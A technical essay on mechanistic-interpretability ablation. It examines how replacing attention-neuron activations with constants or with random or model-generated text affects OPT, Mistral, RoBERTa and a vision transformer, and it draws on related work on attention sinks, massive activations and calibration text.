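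RoBERTa needs a different test because it doesn't predict the next token. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tested the same model in an earlier paper, *Dissecting Language Models*. They picked 15% of the tokens at random. Of these, they masked 80%, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The model then had to predict each original token. The later paper calls its task "token unmasking and de-randomization", which fits this procedure.

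In each model, Pochinkov and colleagues overwrote randomly chosen attention neurons, adding 10% at each step until they had overwritten all of them. At every step they recorded the loss and the top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's most probable answer is correct. They repeated this with three random seeds, each giving a different selection of neurons. These interventions are large. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 4,096 attention neurons, so removing half means overwriting about 65,000 at once.

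The experiments on the language models used six replacement rules. Three set a neuron's activation to a constant: zero, its mean or its peak. The other three used activations from random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT. For the vision transformer, an image of random pixels replaced the three texts.

### The two-part model of damage and peak ablation

Pochinkov and colleagues start from the distributions of the neurons' activations. Most, but not all, are centred on zero. The distribution they plot for one RoBERTa neuron has two peaks, neither at zero. They hypothesize that every neuron has a default activation, usually zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that its activation moves away from this default as it detects relevant features.

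On this hypothesis, overwriting a neuron does damage in two ways. It removes the information the neuron computed from the context, and it pushes the residual stream away from its usual states, which they describe as adding noise. Every constant removes the same information, but the noise grows with the distance between the constant and the neuron's default. They add that later layers may amplify the noise, because the numbers in the residual stream typically grow exponentially from layer to layer.

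These two parts resemble deletion and spoofing, but noise is narrower than spoofing. The working model deals only with constants and their distance from the default, so it doesn't cover a resampled value that is ordinary for the neuron but carries misleading content from another text.

If the hypothesis is right, the least harmful constant is the default itself. Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common value as an estimate of it. For neuron $i$ and bins of width $\epsilon$, the number of activations $f_i(x_j)$ in bin $k$ is

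$$N_i[k] = \#\{\,j : y_k \le f_i(x_j) < y_k + \epsilon\,\}$$

where $y_k$ is the lower edge of the bin. The replacement value is $y_{k^*} + \epsilon/2$, where $k^*$ is the fullest bin.

Suppose a neuron's activations are −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.9 and 2.6, and the bins are 0.1 wide with an edge at zero. Three activations fall between 0 and 0.1, so the peak is that bin's midpoint, 0.05. The two large values pull the mean up to 0.59, though none of the activations is near that value. The peak depends on the bin width, which Pochinkov and colleagues don't report. Very wide bins locate the peak only roughly, and very narrow ones hold so few activations that the fullest bin is a matter of chance. They call their version "naive" and leave faster ways of finding the peak in larger models to future work.

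Comparing the peak with the mean is a small test of the default activation hypothesis, since the mean would be the best constant if the output were linear and the loss were squared error. With half the neurons removed, the peak gave a lower loss than the mean in all three language models, by 0.16 nats in OPT, 0.08 in Mistral and 0.19 in RoBERTa. In the vision transformer, the peak did slightly worse, but by less than the variation between seeds. These results modestly support the hypothesis, though the mean could also have done worse in the language models simply because real models are not linear.

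In OPT the peak also gave steadier results. At 50% removal, accuracy varied between seeds by ±0.19 percentage points with the peak, ±1.84 with the mean and ±2.76 with zero. One possible reason is that a few neurons have defaults far from zero. Setting them to zero would do unusual harm, so the result would depend on whether the random selection included them.

### Results for the language models

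The tables give results with 50% and 90% of attention neurons removed. Pochinkov and colleagues do not define the ± figures, which are presumably standard deviations over the three seeds. The first table shows the loss in nats.

| Neurons removed | Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 |
| 50% | Zero | 3.19 ± 0.24 | 2.49 ± 0.06 | 5.33 ± 0.33 |
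| 50% | Mean | 3.09 ± 0.14 | 2.43 ± 0.07 | 5.19 ± 0.03 |
| 50% | Peak | 2.93 ± 0.01 | 2.35 ± 0.08 | 5.00 ± 0.09 |
| 50% | Random characters | 4.53 ± 0.20 | 4.52 ± 0.16 | 8.68 ± 0.22 |
| 50% | Token IDs | 4.89 ± 0.13 | 4.71 ± 0.15 | 7.85 ± 0.18 |
| 50% | OPT-generated text | 4.26 ± 0.16 | 5.88 ± 0.10 | 10.09 ± 0.20 |
| 90% | Zero | 6.90 ± 0.10 | 6.75 ± 0.04 | 12.99 ± 0.54 |
| 90% | Mean | 6.35 ± 0.06 | 6.87 ± 0.12 | 13.31 ± 0.60 |
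| 90% | Peak | 6.33 ± 0.04 | 6.45 ± 0.03 | 13.53 ± 0.81 |
| 90% | Random characters | 8.40 ± 0.15 | 12.71 ± 0.18 | 14.37 ± 0.06 |
| 90% | Token IDs | 7.80 ± 0.11 | 7.25 ± 0.03 | 11.32 ± 0.09 |
| 90% | OPT-generated text | 8.67 ± 0.09 | 10.80 ± 0.08 | 20.85 ± 0.19 |

The second table shows top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Neurons removed | Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
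| None | – | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 |
| 50% | Zero | 41.77 ± 2.76 | 48.03 ± 0.50 | 48.69 ± 3.75 |
| 50% | Mean | 42.39 ± 1.84 | 49.71 ± 0.70 | 51.10 ± 1.41 |
| 50% | Peak | 44.54 ± 0.19 | 51.30 ± 0.05 | 52.55 ± 1.27 |
| 50% | Random characters | 25.97 ± 2.24 | 27.01 ± 1.12 | 18.57 ± 0.93 |
| 50% | Token IDs | 27.51 ± 1.02 | 26.10 ± 1.34 | 24.83 ± 1.84 |
| 50% | OPT-generated text | 29.90 ± 1.65 | 17.93 ± 0.33 | 16.10 ± 1.12 |
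| 90% | Zero | 11.05 ± 0.53 | 9.53 ± 0.34 | 11.20 ± 0.60 |
| 90% | Mean | 12.59 ± 0.39 | 10.84 ± 0.32 | 10.46 ± 0.22 |
| 90% | Peak | 12.81 ± 0.29 | 11.70 ± 0.26 | 6.37 ± 0.62 |
| 90% | Random characters | 6.18 ± 0.43 | 1.03 ± 0.12 | 3.19 ± 0.33 |
| 90% | Token IDs | 7.35 ± 0.46 | 7.41 ± 0.25 | 7.55 ± 0.06 |
| 90% | OPT-generated text | 5.55 ± 0.17 | 4.11 ± 0.09 | 2.26 ± 0.18 |

At 50% removal, every replacement text did more damage than every constant on both measures in all three models. Mistral kept about half its answers correct when the replacement values were constants, but at most 27% when they came from another text.

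Li and Janson's argument implies that any rise in loss beyond the rise with the peak is spoofing. Mistral's loss rose by 0.46 nats with the peak and by 3.99 nats with generated text, so at least 3.53 nats of the rise with generated text, or 88%, is spoofing. For the other combinations of text and model at 50% removal, the minimum share is between 66% and 84%. Treating the full rise in loss as the value of the neurons' information would therefore overestimate that value at least threefold in most cases.

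### How the order of the texts changes

At 50% removal, generated text gave the lowest loss in OPT, random characters in Mistral and token IDs in RoBERTa. Generated text gave the highest loss in both Mistral and RoBERTa.

Some of these differences are too small to trust with three seeds. Random characters and token IDs are only 0.19 nats apart in Mistral, and generated text beats random characters by only 0.27 nats in OPT. Generated text differs much more clearly from token IDs. Its loss was 0.63 nats lower in OPT, but 1.17 higher in Mistral and 2.24 higher in RoBERTa.

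A possible explanation is that OPT generated the text. Its own output should produce normal internal states in OPT, whereas Mistral and RoBERTa were processing another model's output. However, both of those models were trained on writing by many different people, so a passage from OPT should be more like their training data than random characters are. It is also unclear what the passages were like, because Pochinkov and colleagues do not give the prompt, the sampling settings or the size of the OPT model. Small models can get stuck repeating a phrase, and such text could produce quite unusual activations.

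The results at 90% removal also fit this explanation poorly. Generated text became the most harmful of the three in OPT as well, with a loss of 8.67, and token IDs gave the lowest loss in every language model. In Mistral, the loss was 7.25 with token IDs, only 0.38 nats higher than with the mean, but 12.71 with random characters. The choice between these two kinds of nonsense therefore mattered far more than the choice between token IDs and the mean.

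The change between 50% and 90% may occur because the model starts predicting how the replacement text continues. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and at 90% most of its neurons carry values from the replacement text. Coherent text would then lead to confident predictions about the wrong subject. Unrelated tokens give little indication of what comes next, so the model would spread its probability widely and the loss would stay moderate. Random characters would make the model assign more probability to stray characters, which are rare in ordinary writing.

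This would explain Mistral's very poor results with random characters, although the effect seems to be much weaker in OPT. A list of the tokens that the ablated models predicted would help test the idea, but Pochinkov and colleagues report only loss and accuracy.

### Losses worse than uniform guessing

A model that knew nothing about a text could give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With $V$ tokens, each would get $1/V$, and the loss would be

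$$-\ln\frac{1}{V} = \ln V$$

Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of about 10.4 nats. OPT and RoBERTa have about 50,000 tokens each, which gives 10.8.

With 90% of its neurons overwritten with activations from random characters, Mistral had a loss of 12.71. It gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 1 in 330,000, roughly a tenth of what uniform guessing would give. The model was therefore confidently wrong, putting most of its probability on other tokens, and its accuracy was 1.03%. Generated text also raised Mistral's loss above that of uniform guessing, to 10.80.

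A model can be misled and still have a loss below the uniform level, because it can beat uniform guessing just by favouring common tokens, which in the Pile include line breaks, full stops, commas and "the". The ablated models also keep their MLPs and the residual stream, so they still have direct access to the current token. OPT's losses of 7.80 to 8.67 at 90% removal are better than uniform guessing, but they may be worse than OPT could achieve from the current token alone.

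Common tokens also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. An accuracy of 5 to 10% may mean only that the model still predicts a comma or a line break where one is likely. Pochinkov and Schoots's earlier work addressed this by adding a measure that ignores the 50 most common tokens, but the later experiment used only ordinary accuracy. If that experiment followed the earlier procedure, a tenth of the tokens RoBERTa was tested on were unchanged, so a model that copied its input would get about 10% right. RoBERTa's accuracy at 90% removal was barely higher, at 11.20% with zeros and 10.46% with means.

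RoBERTa's losses at 90% removal exceeded the uniform level under all six rules, including the three constants, but they may not be comparable with the other models' losses. The intact RoBERTa had the highest accuracy of the three models, at 73%, but also the highest loss, at 3.75 nats, twice Mistral's. Even if its loss averaged a full nat on the tokens it predicted correctly, it would have to average about 11 nats on the rest, which is worse than uniform guessing. Pochinkov and colleagues do not comment on this. They may have computed the two measures over different sets of tokens.

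Replacing activations with constants can also make a model confidently wrong, so a loss above the uniform level is not specific to nonsense text. Pochinkov and Schoots found this in Llama 2 7B when they set neurons to zero. After two steps, each removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons, the model's loss sometimes rose above 11.5 nats (reported as a perplexity of more than 100,000), which is worse than uniform guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They did not see this when they removed only attention neurons, and they suspect it came from losing a few MLP neurons with very large activations, which affect how later layers rescale the residual stream.

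### The vision transformer

Replacing the vision transformer's activations with those from random pixels did more damage than replacing them with constants, but the relative difference was smaller than with replacement texts in the language models. At 50% removal, accuracy fell from 80.3% to between 47.7% and 48.7% with the three constants, and to 39.3% with random pixels. The loss rose by about 1.7 nats with constants and 2.45 nats with random pixels.

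Accuracy varied by ±5.38 points between seeds with mean ablation, but by less than one point between the three constants. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that almost all of the damage depends on which neurons they removed, not on the replacement rule. That holds for the constants, but random pixels lowered accuracy by a further nine points.

At 90% removal, all four losses were between 6.99 and 7.13 nats, just above the 6.9 nats of uniform guessing among 1,000 classes, and accuracy was at most 0.5%. These results are too close to chance for a useful comparison. This model forms its answer at a special position that receives information about the picture only through attention, so without attention it can't do much better than chance under any replacement rule.

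### Where the text of the paper and its table disagree

Pochinkov and colleagues write that random tokens caused the least degradation of the three resampling methods in OPT and Mistral. Their table supports this at 90% removal but not at 50%. At 50%, random tokens gave the highest loss of the three in OPT and the second highest in Mistral, and they came second on accuracy in both models. The claim refers to graphs that cover every step from 10% to 100%, so it may be a fair description of the curves as a whole, but it is misleading for someone who plans to remove half the neurons or fewer.

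They also write that beyond 75% removal in RoBERTa, token IDs performed best of all the methods on both measures. At 90% removal, token IDs did have the lowest loss, at 11.32, compared with 12.99 for zero, the best constant. But their accuracy was only 7.55%, below 11.20% for zero and 10.46% for the mean.

Accuracy and loss can disagree because the loss depends on how much probability the correct token receives, even when the model's top answer is wrong. RoBERTa was right more often with zeros than with token IDs, but it must have given the correct token much less probability when it was wrong. A researcher would conclude that token IDs did more damage than zeros if they looked only at accuracy, and less if they looked only at the loss.

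RoBERTa's result on loss is consistent with Li and Janson's theorem that no independent replacement can do less damage than the best constant, because zero, mean and peak were all poor constants here. The theorem implies that some set of constants, possibly different at each position, would give RoBERTa a loss of 11.32 or less. All three constants that Pochinkov and colleagues tried were therefore at least 1.67 nats worse than the best available.

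A smaller inconsistency concerns which constant ranks second to the peak. The results section places the mean slightly ahead of zero in OPT and Mistral, but the discussion calls zero the close second. In the table, the mean beats zero in seven of the eight comparisons for these two models, all except Mistral's loss at 90% removal. The two papers also disagree here, since Pochinkov and Schoots had reported from early tests that using means instead of zeros did not work well for attention neurons.

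### What the experiment leaves unclear

The most important missing condition is ordinary text. The constants and the replacement texts differ in two respects, and the experiment changed both together:

| | From ordinary text | From random or generated text |
|---|---|---|
| One typical value per neuron | Mean and peak ablation | Not tested |
| Activations from a particular text | Not tested | The three replacement texts |

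Replacing activations with those from another Pile document would have filled one gap. If this had done nearly as much damage as random characters, the harm would come mainly from inserting a particular text's content. If it had done little more damage than the mean activations, the harm would come mainly from the strangeness of the replacement text. Using activations averaged over random characters would have filled the other gap.

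In the linear case, resampling from ordinary text raises the loss by twice as much as mean ablation. At 50% removal, the three replacement texts raised it by 2.4 to 7.4 times as much. The linear formula is unreliable for ablations this large, so the excess over 2 isn't a reliable measure of the effect of unnatural text. At 90% removal the multiples were 0.8 to 2.2, so they don't follow a simple rule.

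The results give one reason to doubt that the strangeness of the replacement text explains most of the harm. Generated text is the closest of the three to ordinary writing, yet it did the most damage in Mistral and RoBERTa at 50% removal, and in OPT and RoBERTa at 90%.

It is also unclear what Pochinkov and colleagues inserted. They write of "sampling random tokens" and "random token ID resampling", but neither phrase specifies how they drew the IDs. If they shuffled the tokens of a real text, its familiar vocabulary might help explain why token IDs did comparatively little harm at 90% removal.

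They also don't make clear whether a neuron received the same value at every position. They define ablation as replacing an activation with "some constant", but summarize resampling as using "some values from some different input". Three procedures would fit these descriptions: copying activations position by position, using one activation from the random text at every position, and averaging a neuron's activations over the random text. Averaging would make the experiment a form of mean ablation, with means from the wrong kind of text, rather than resampling.

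These procedures could produce quite different losses. Later attention layers average over positions, which partly cancels errors that vary across positions but not an error that is the same at every position. Using one activation throughout could therefore raise the loss more than copying a whole sequence, and the result would depend heavily on which activation the experimenter drew.

The Python package *taker*, built for studying activations, appears to be Pochinkov's own. The documentation of an early version describes a tool that sets neurons to zero "or some other constant", with one value per neuron. The PyPI documentation for a later version also describes a tool that replaces activations at particular token positions. The experimenters could have used either approach.

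Pochinkov and colleagues do not report how many replacement texts of each kind they used or how long the texts were. If they used only one passage of generated text, the ± figures would not reflect how much another passage might have changed the result. They also do not mention treating the first position differently, though activations there can be very large.

The experiment did not test whether the choice of text affects which neurons look important. The neurons were chosen at random, and each condition gives one loss for thousands of them together. Comparing the average losses from two texts therefore doesn't show whether they would rank the neurons in the same order. To find out, a researcher would have to remove neurons one at a time, or in small groups, and compare the rankings from each text.

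Results from randomly selected components can also be a poor guide to the few that matter most for a task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this for whole attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance on it by 40.6%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

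### Later work on newer models

The four models in the experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison of replacement texts on newer ones. The closest later study, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, uses GPT-2 small, which is older still. It compares zero, mean and resampled values, along with random values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real activations. All the real activations come from prompts for a single task, so the study compares ways of choosing a value rather than kinds of text.

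The random values from a normal distribution would be useful to add to the 2024 design because they match the usual average and spread of each activation but carry no content from any text. If they did much less damage than activations from an ordinary document, the difference would have to come from how real activations vary together or from the finer shape of their distributions.

In the same Llama experiment, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that replacing the five heads with their means lowered performance on GSM8K by 36.3%, close to the 40.6% for zeros. On arithmetic, the drops were 55.4% for means and 60.2% for zeros. The small differences between zero and mean ablation in OPT and Mistral therefore seem to extend to at least one newer model.

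The close agreement between zero and mean ablation in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* is weaker support than it looks. That study averaged the activations of all units in all layers and inserted that number everywhere, instead of giving each unit its own mean. The overall average can be close to zero even if many units have means far from zero, and inserting it is then almost the same as inserting zero.

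Researchers who remove many attention heads at once may now avoid unnatural text altogether. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) inserts averages from natural text at every position. It removes 1% to 20% of the heads, far less than the 50% and 90% in the 2024 tables. For one measure, it compares the results with those from sixteen random sets of heads.

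## What unnatural text does to a model's activations

In the linear example, the damage depended on a neuron's mean and variance on the replacement text. Pochinkov and colleagues did not report either for their three texts, so the evidence has to come from studies with other aims. These show how unusual text changes where attention heads get their information, and which texts misrepresent a model's normal activations.

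### Massive activations and attention sinks

An attention neuron's activation is a weighted average over the positions its head can attend to, so it depends on how the head's attention is distributed. In many language models, most heads place a large share of their attention on one token that has little to do with the content, called an attention sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It typically goes to the first token, which is the only one that every position can attend to.

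The sink token usually also has a few enormous values in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these massive activations and loosely defines them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. There were at most four in any text, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

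These values hardly depend on what the text is about. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) became infinite when Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, but stayed at 5.47 when they set each to its mean. The four values are an extreme version of neuron B in the linear example.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token produces massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes it toward a direction that an early MLP amplifies strongly. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so even a nonsense text will usually start with a normal attention sink.

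*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested whether the large activations cause the sink by zeroing the MLP output that creates them at the first token. No sink formed in any later layer. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different normalization steps, and these models had sinks but much smaller activations, so a model can learn to form a sink without such large activations.

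The attention neurons do not hold massive values, because each layer first rescales its input. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the vectors that heads average in Llama 3 8B are much smaller for the first token than for other tokens. A head that attends mostly to the first token therefore produces little output, and its neurons stay near zero. This fits Pochinkov and colleagues' hypothesis that most neurons have a default activation of about zero.

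It also suggests that when activations are moved between positions, the direction matters. Moving attention activations from the first position to the middle of a text inserts small values, much like zero ablation. The reverse move is riskier in an early layer because it could prevent the massive activations from forming, and all later positions depend on them. None of these studies tested this by resampling.

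Copying activations position by position protects the first token but not the other places where massive activations occur. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has them at the first full stop instead of the first token, unless the text begins with the special marker for the start of a sequence. If the first full stop is at position 12 in the test text and position 30 in the replacement text, the massive activations at position 12 will be replaced with those of an ordinary token. The result could also depend on whether the text begins with the marker, which Pochinkov and colleagues do not mention.

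The risk differs between models. In OPT, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), so there may be no single early step to protect. Some newer designs largely avoid massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a maximum activation of 17,536 in a baseline model and 378 in a model with gated attention, which uses learned gates that can reduce attention's output.

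### Random characters and random token IDs

Gu and colleagues measured how random tokens affect attention sinks. They used sequences of 64 tokens and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
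| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Most attention heads kept their sink when the input was random tokens. The largest change was in Mistral, where more than a fifth of heads lost it. Neurons in those heads probably take larger and more varied values than usual, because the heads average over random tokens instead of attending mostly to the first one.

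Some heads depend mainly on position or on matching tokens, so they can work normally on nonsense. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a small transformer with two attention layers on sequences in which a stretch of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. The model learned to continue the second copy. It could still do so when they lengthened the repeated stretch to 25 tokens and drew the tokens uniformly instead of from the skewed training distribution. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, found the earlier occurrence of the current token and copied what came after it.

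A replacement text of uniformly drawn token IDs gives an induction head almost nothing to copy. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, measured several kinds of text in passages of 2,048 tokens. These are their figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Text | Perplexity | Tokens that occurred earlier in the passage | Share of vocabulary used |
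|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 8.65 | 64% | 18% |
| Wikipedia (WikiText) | 6.75 | 65% | 16% |
| Uniformly drawn token IDs | 761,000 | 1% | 87% |
| Another model's text (Cosmopedia) | 3.37 | 55% | 18% |
| Llama's own text | 6.29 | 66% | 15% |

Nearly two thirds of the tokens in an ordinary passage have already occurred in it, compared with only 1% in a passage of random token IDs. Induction heads rely on repeated tokens, so they probably stay mostly inactive on random IDs. Resampling an induction neuron's activation from such a passage would replace it with the value the neuron has when there is nothing to copy, which may be close to its default.

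The perplexity of 761,000 corresponds to a loss of 13.5 nats, which is worse than the 11.8 nats of uniform guessing over Llama's 128,256 tokens. This doesn't have to mean that the model confidently predicts particular tokens. Suppose it ignores the context and predicts tokens by how common they are in ordinary text, with the $r$-th most common token getting a probability proportional to $1/r$ (Zipf's law). Its average loss on uniformly drawn tokens would be

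$$\ln H_V + \frac{1}{V}\sum_{r=1}^{V} \ln r \;\approx\; \ln H_V + \ln V - 1$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_V = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1V$. For Llama this gives 13.3 nats, close to the measured value. The match is worse for Gemma 2B, whose loss on random IDs was 15.3 nats when the formula gives about 14.0.

The same kind of prediction may explain why activations from random token IDs did comparatively little harm when they overwrote 90% of neurons. If ordinary text follows Zipf's law, predicting from token frequency alone would give a loss of about 7.3 nats with Mistral's vocabulary and 7.6 with OPT's. The measured losses were 7.25 for Mistral and 7.80 for OPT. Zipf's law is only approximate, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it is consistent with the idea that activations from random tokens lead a model to spread its probability over common tokens.

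Uniform sampling also picks tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared. They asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, gave the failures to ChatGPT, and listed 141 candidates that caused strange behaviour. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated as "distribute". For many of the strangest tokens, the embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) was unusually close to the average of all embeddings.

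A passage of 2,048 token IDs drawn uniformly at random would contain about six of these 141 tokens, while an ordinary page would almost never contain one. Six tokens are probably too few to explain much of the damage, although one could matter if it came first. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the few tokens that did not produce massive activations at the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings had barely moved from their initial values. Llama 2 7B had 113 such tokens out of 32,000, so a random text would rarely begin with one.

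Random characters pose a different problem, because the tokenizer cuts them into very short pieces. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested whether unusual pieces alone disturb a model. They kept the text of programming problems the same but split it in unusual ways, for example "probable" into "prob" and "able", and measured how far this moved the residual stream of OLMo-2 7B at the last token of the prompt. During training, the shift shrank considerably in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Typing errors had a similar effect.

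So a trained model can partly recover a familiar word from unfamiliar pieces. Random characters contain no familiar words, and the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to them. The closest measurements are in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024), for which Paglieri, Dash and colleagues recorded activations on English, many other languages and random punctuation. They recorded at the attention output projection, close to the neurons in the main experiment. Activations were more spread out on other languages than on English, and OPT 6.7B had the most extreme values of the models tested. Mistral 7B's activations stayed within a narrow range in every language. Paglieri and colleagues discuss the spread only for real languages, so how much it widens on random punctuation is unclear.

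In the ablation experiment, random characters raised Mistral's loss at least as much as OPT's, despite the narrow range of Mistral's activations. Small activations can still have large effects if the weights that multiply them are large.

### Shuffled text

None of the experiments described here, on ablation, sinks or model compression, measured the effect of shuffled text. But because we know what individual heads compute, we can make some predictions about which neurons shuffling would affect.

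Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. For a given current token and position, their combined effect on a later neuron is approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\, c(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is a weight that depends on the position, and $c(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from that token. Gibson found hundreds of first-layer MLP neurons that respond to sums like this. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with tokens such as "favour" and "Labour" pushing it one way and "favor" and "color" the other.

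If the weights $p_i$ were equal over 200 tokens, shuffling those tokens would not change the sum. But the weights fall off slowly with distance, so shuffling has some effect, mainly when it moves distant tokens close to the current one. These neurons should therefore take fairly normal values on a shuffled page. Shuffling a long document that changes subject halfway would disturb them more, because it mixes the two subjects.

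Shuffling may leave the neurons of previous-token heads with a normal range of values, even though these heads depend on local order. If a first-layer head gives all its weight to the previous token, its activations depend almost entirely on which token that is. Shuffling keeps the same tokens, so each neuron's mean and variance over the whole passage would be nearly the same as in the original text. Token IDs drawn uniformly at random would change both. In the linear case, replacing such a neuron's activations with values from shuffled text would then do no more damage than using values from ordinary text.

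Shuffling is likely to affect later layers more, because they combine neighbouring tokens into words and phrases that the shuffled text no longer contains. Induction heads would still find earlier occurrences of the same token, but the token that came after it would seldom be the right one to copy.

An experiment could separate the effects of local and long-range order by shuffling tokens only within blocks of, say, 5, 50 or 500 tokens and recording each neuron's mean and variance. Neurons that depend on phrases should change even with the smallest blocks, while neurons that respond to a page's topic should change only with the largest.

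### Text written by a model

The properties of generated text depend heavily on the method used to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling excludes the least likely ones.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues measured how much repetition these choices cause in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2025). They had several models continue the first 32 tokens of 300 texts (Wikipedia articles, stories and news). The table shows the percentage of distinct tokens among the last 96 tokens, for texts with a total length of 128 or 256 tokens. The sampled texts used top-p sampling with a temperature of 0.7.

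| Writer | Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Greedy | 25.1 | 17.0 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Sampled | 38.8 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Greedy | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Sampled | 58.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 48.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sampled | 62.1 | 57.0 |

All three models repeated themselves more than people did, and the repetition got worse as the text went on. In the longer greedy texts, TinyLlama used only about 16 different tokens in its last 96. No OPT model was tested, but OPT 1.3B is about the same size as TinyLlama, so its greedy text could be similarly repetitive.

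Severe repetition can change a model's internal state as well as the content it processes. Gu and colleagues found that repeating a single token completely removed the attention sinks in Mistral and Llama. These models encode only the distance between tokens, so identical tokens at the start of a text all have the same internal state. Each of these tokens has massive activations, and attention is divided among them. GPT-2 XL kept most of its sinks because it learns a separate vector for each position, which distinguishes the first token from its copies.

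*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports similar results for newer models, including Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2 7B. In sequences of one token repeated 16 times, between 75% and 96% of heads gave the first token more than 20% of their attention, but fewer than 1% gave it more than 30%. Even attention would give it 21% on average, so the heads seem to have spread their attention almost evenly.

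*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons that mark the first token also respond strongly to a long run of one token, even when the run starts partway through the text. One test on Llama 2 used an ordinary prefix followed by 500 copies of a word such as "cat". A model stuck in a loop more often repeats whole phrases, which may have a weaker effect.

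This could help explain why OPT-generated text did so much more harm in Mistral than in OPT at 50% removal. OPT learns a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, so it may keep its sinks on repetitive text that disrupts Mistral's. But RoBERTa also learns position vectors, and generated text did more harm in RoBERTa than random or shuffled text. Without the generated passages, we can't tell whether repetition played any part.

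A model can predict another model's text better than its own. Williams and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.29 for Llama 3.1 8B on its own sampled text, but only 3.37 on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts generated by the larger model Mixtral. Text sampled at a temperature of 1 reflects all of a model's uncertainty, including its unlikely choices. Mixtral had been tuned to follow instructions and was given set topics, which probably made its text more uniform. Low perplexity alone therefore doesn't show that a text resembles the model's training data.

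### Compression as a parallel test

Engineers who compress models also have to choose what text to run through them. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, and quantization stores weights with fewer bits. Many methods first run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration text, to see which activations are large. The pruning method Wanda, for example, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the overall size of the activations it receives. If the calibration text produces unusual activations, the method may remove the wrong weights.

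Williams and colleagues compared calibration texts from different sources on five models, using two pruning and two quantization methods. They drew five calibration sets from each source, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. To have a model generate its own calibration text, they prompted it with only the start-of-sequence token and sampled at a temperature of 1. They measured each compressed model's average accuracy on standard tasks. The table shows the results for pruning half the weights with SparseGPT.

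| Calibration text | OPT 6.7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 57.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| Web pages | 52.8 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia | 51.6 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Random token IDs | 47.7 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Another model's text | 50.9 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| The model's own text | 52.7 | 56.8 | 53.8 |

Random token IDs gave the worst pruned model in every case, by 2 to 4 points. The model's own text did about as well as web pages, and better than Mixtral's text, even though Mixtral's text was easier for Llama to predict. For Gemma 2B, sampling at low temperatures throughout gave substantially worse results, as one would expect if repetitive text produces unrepresentative activations.

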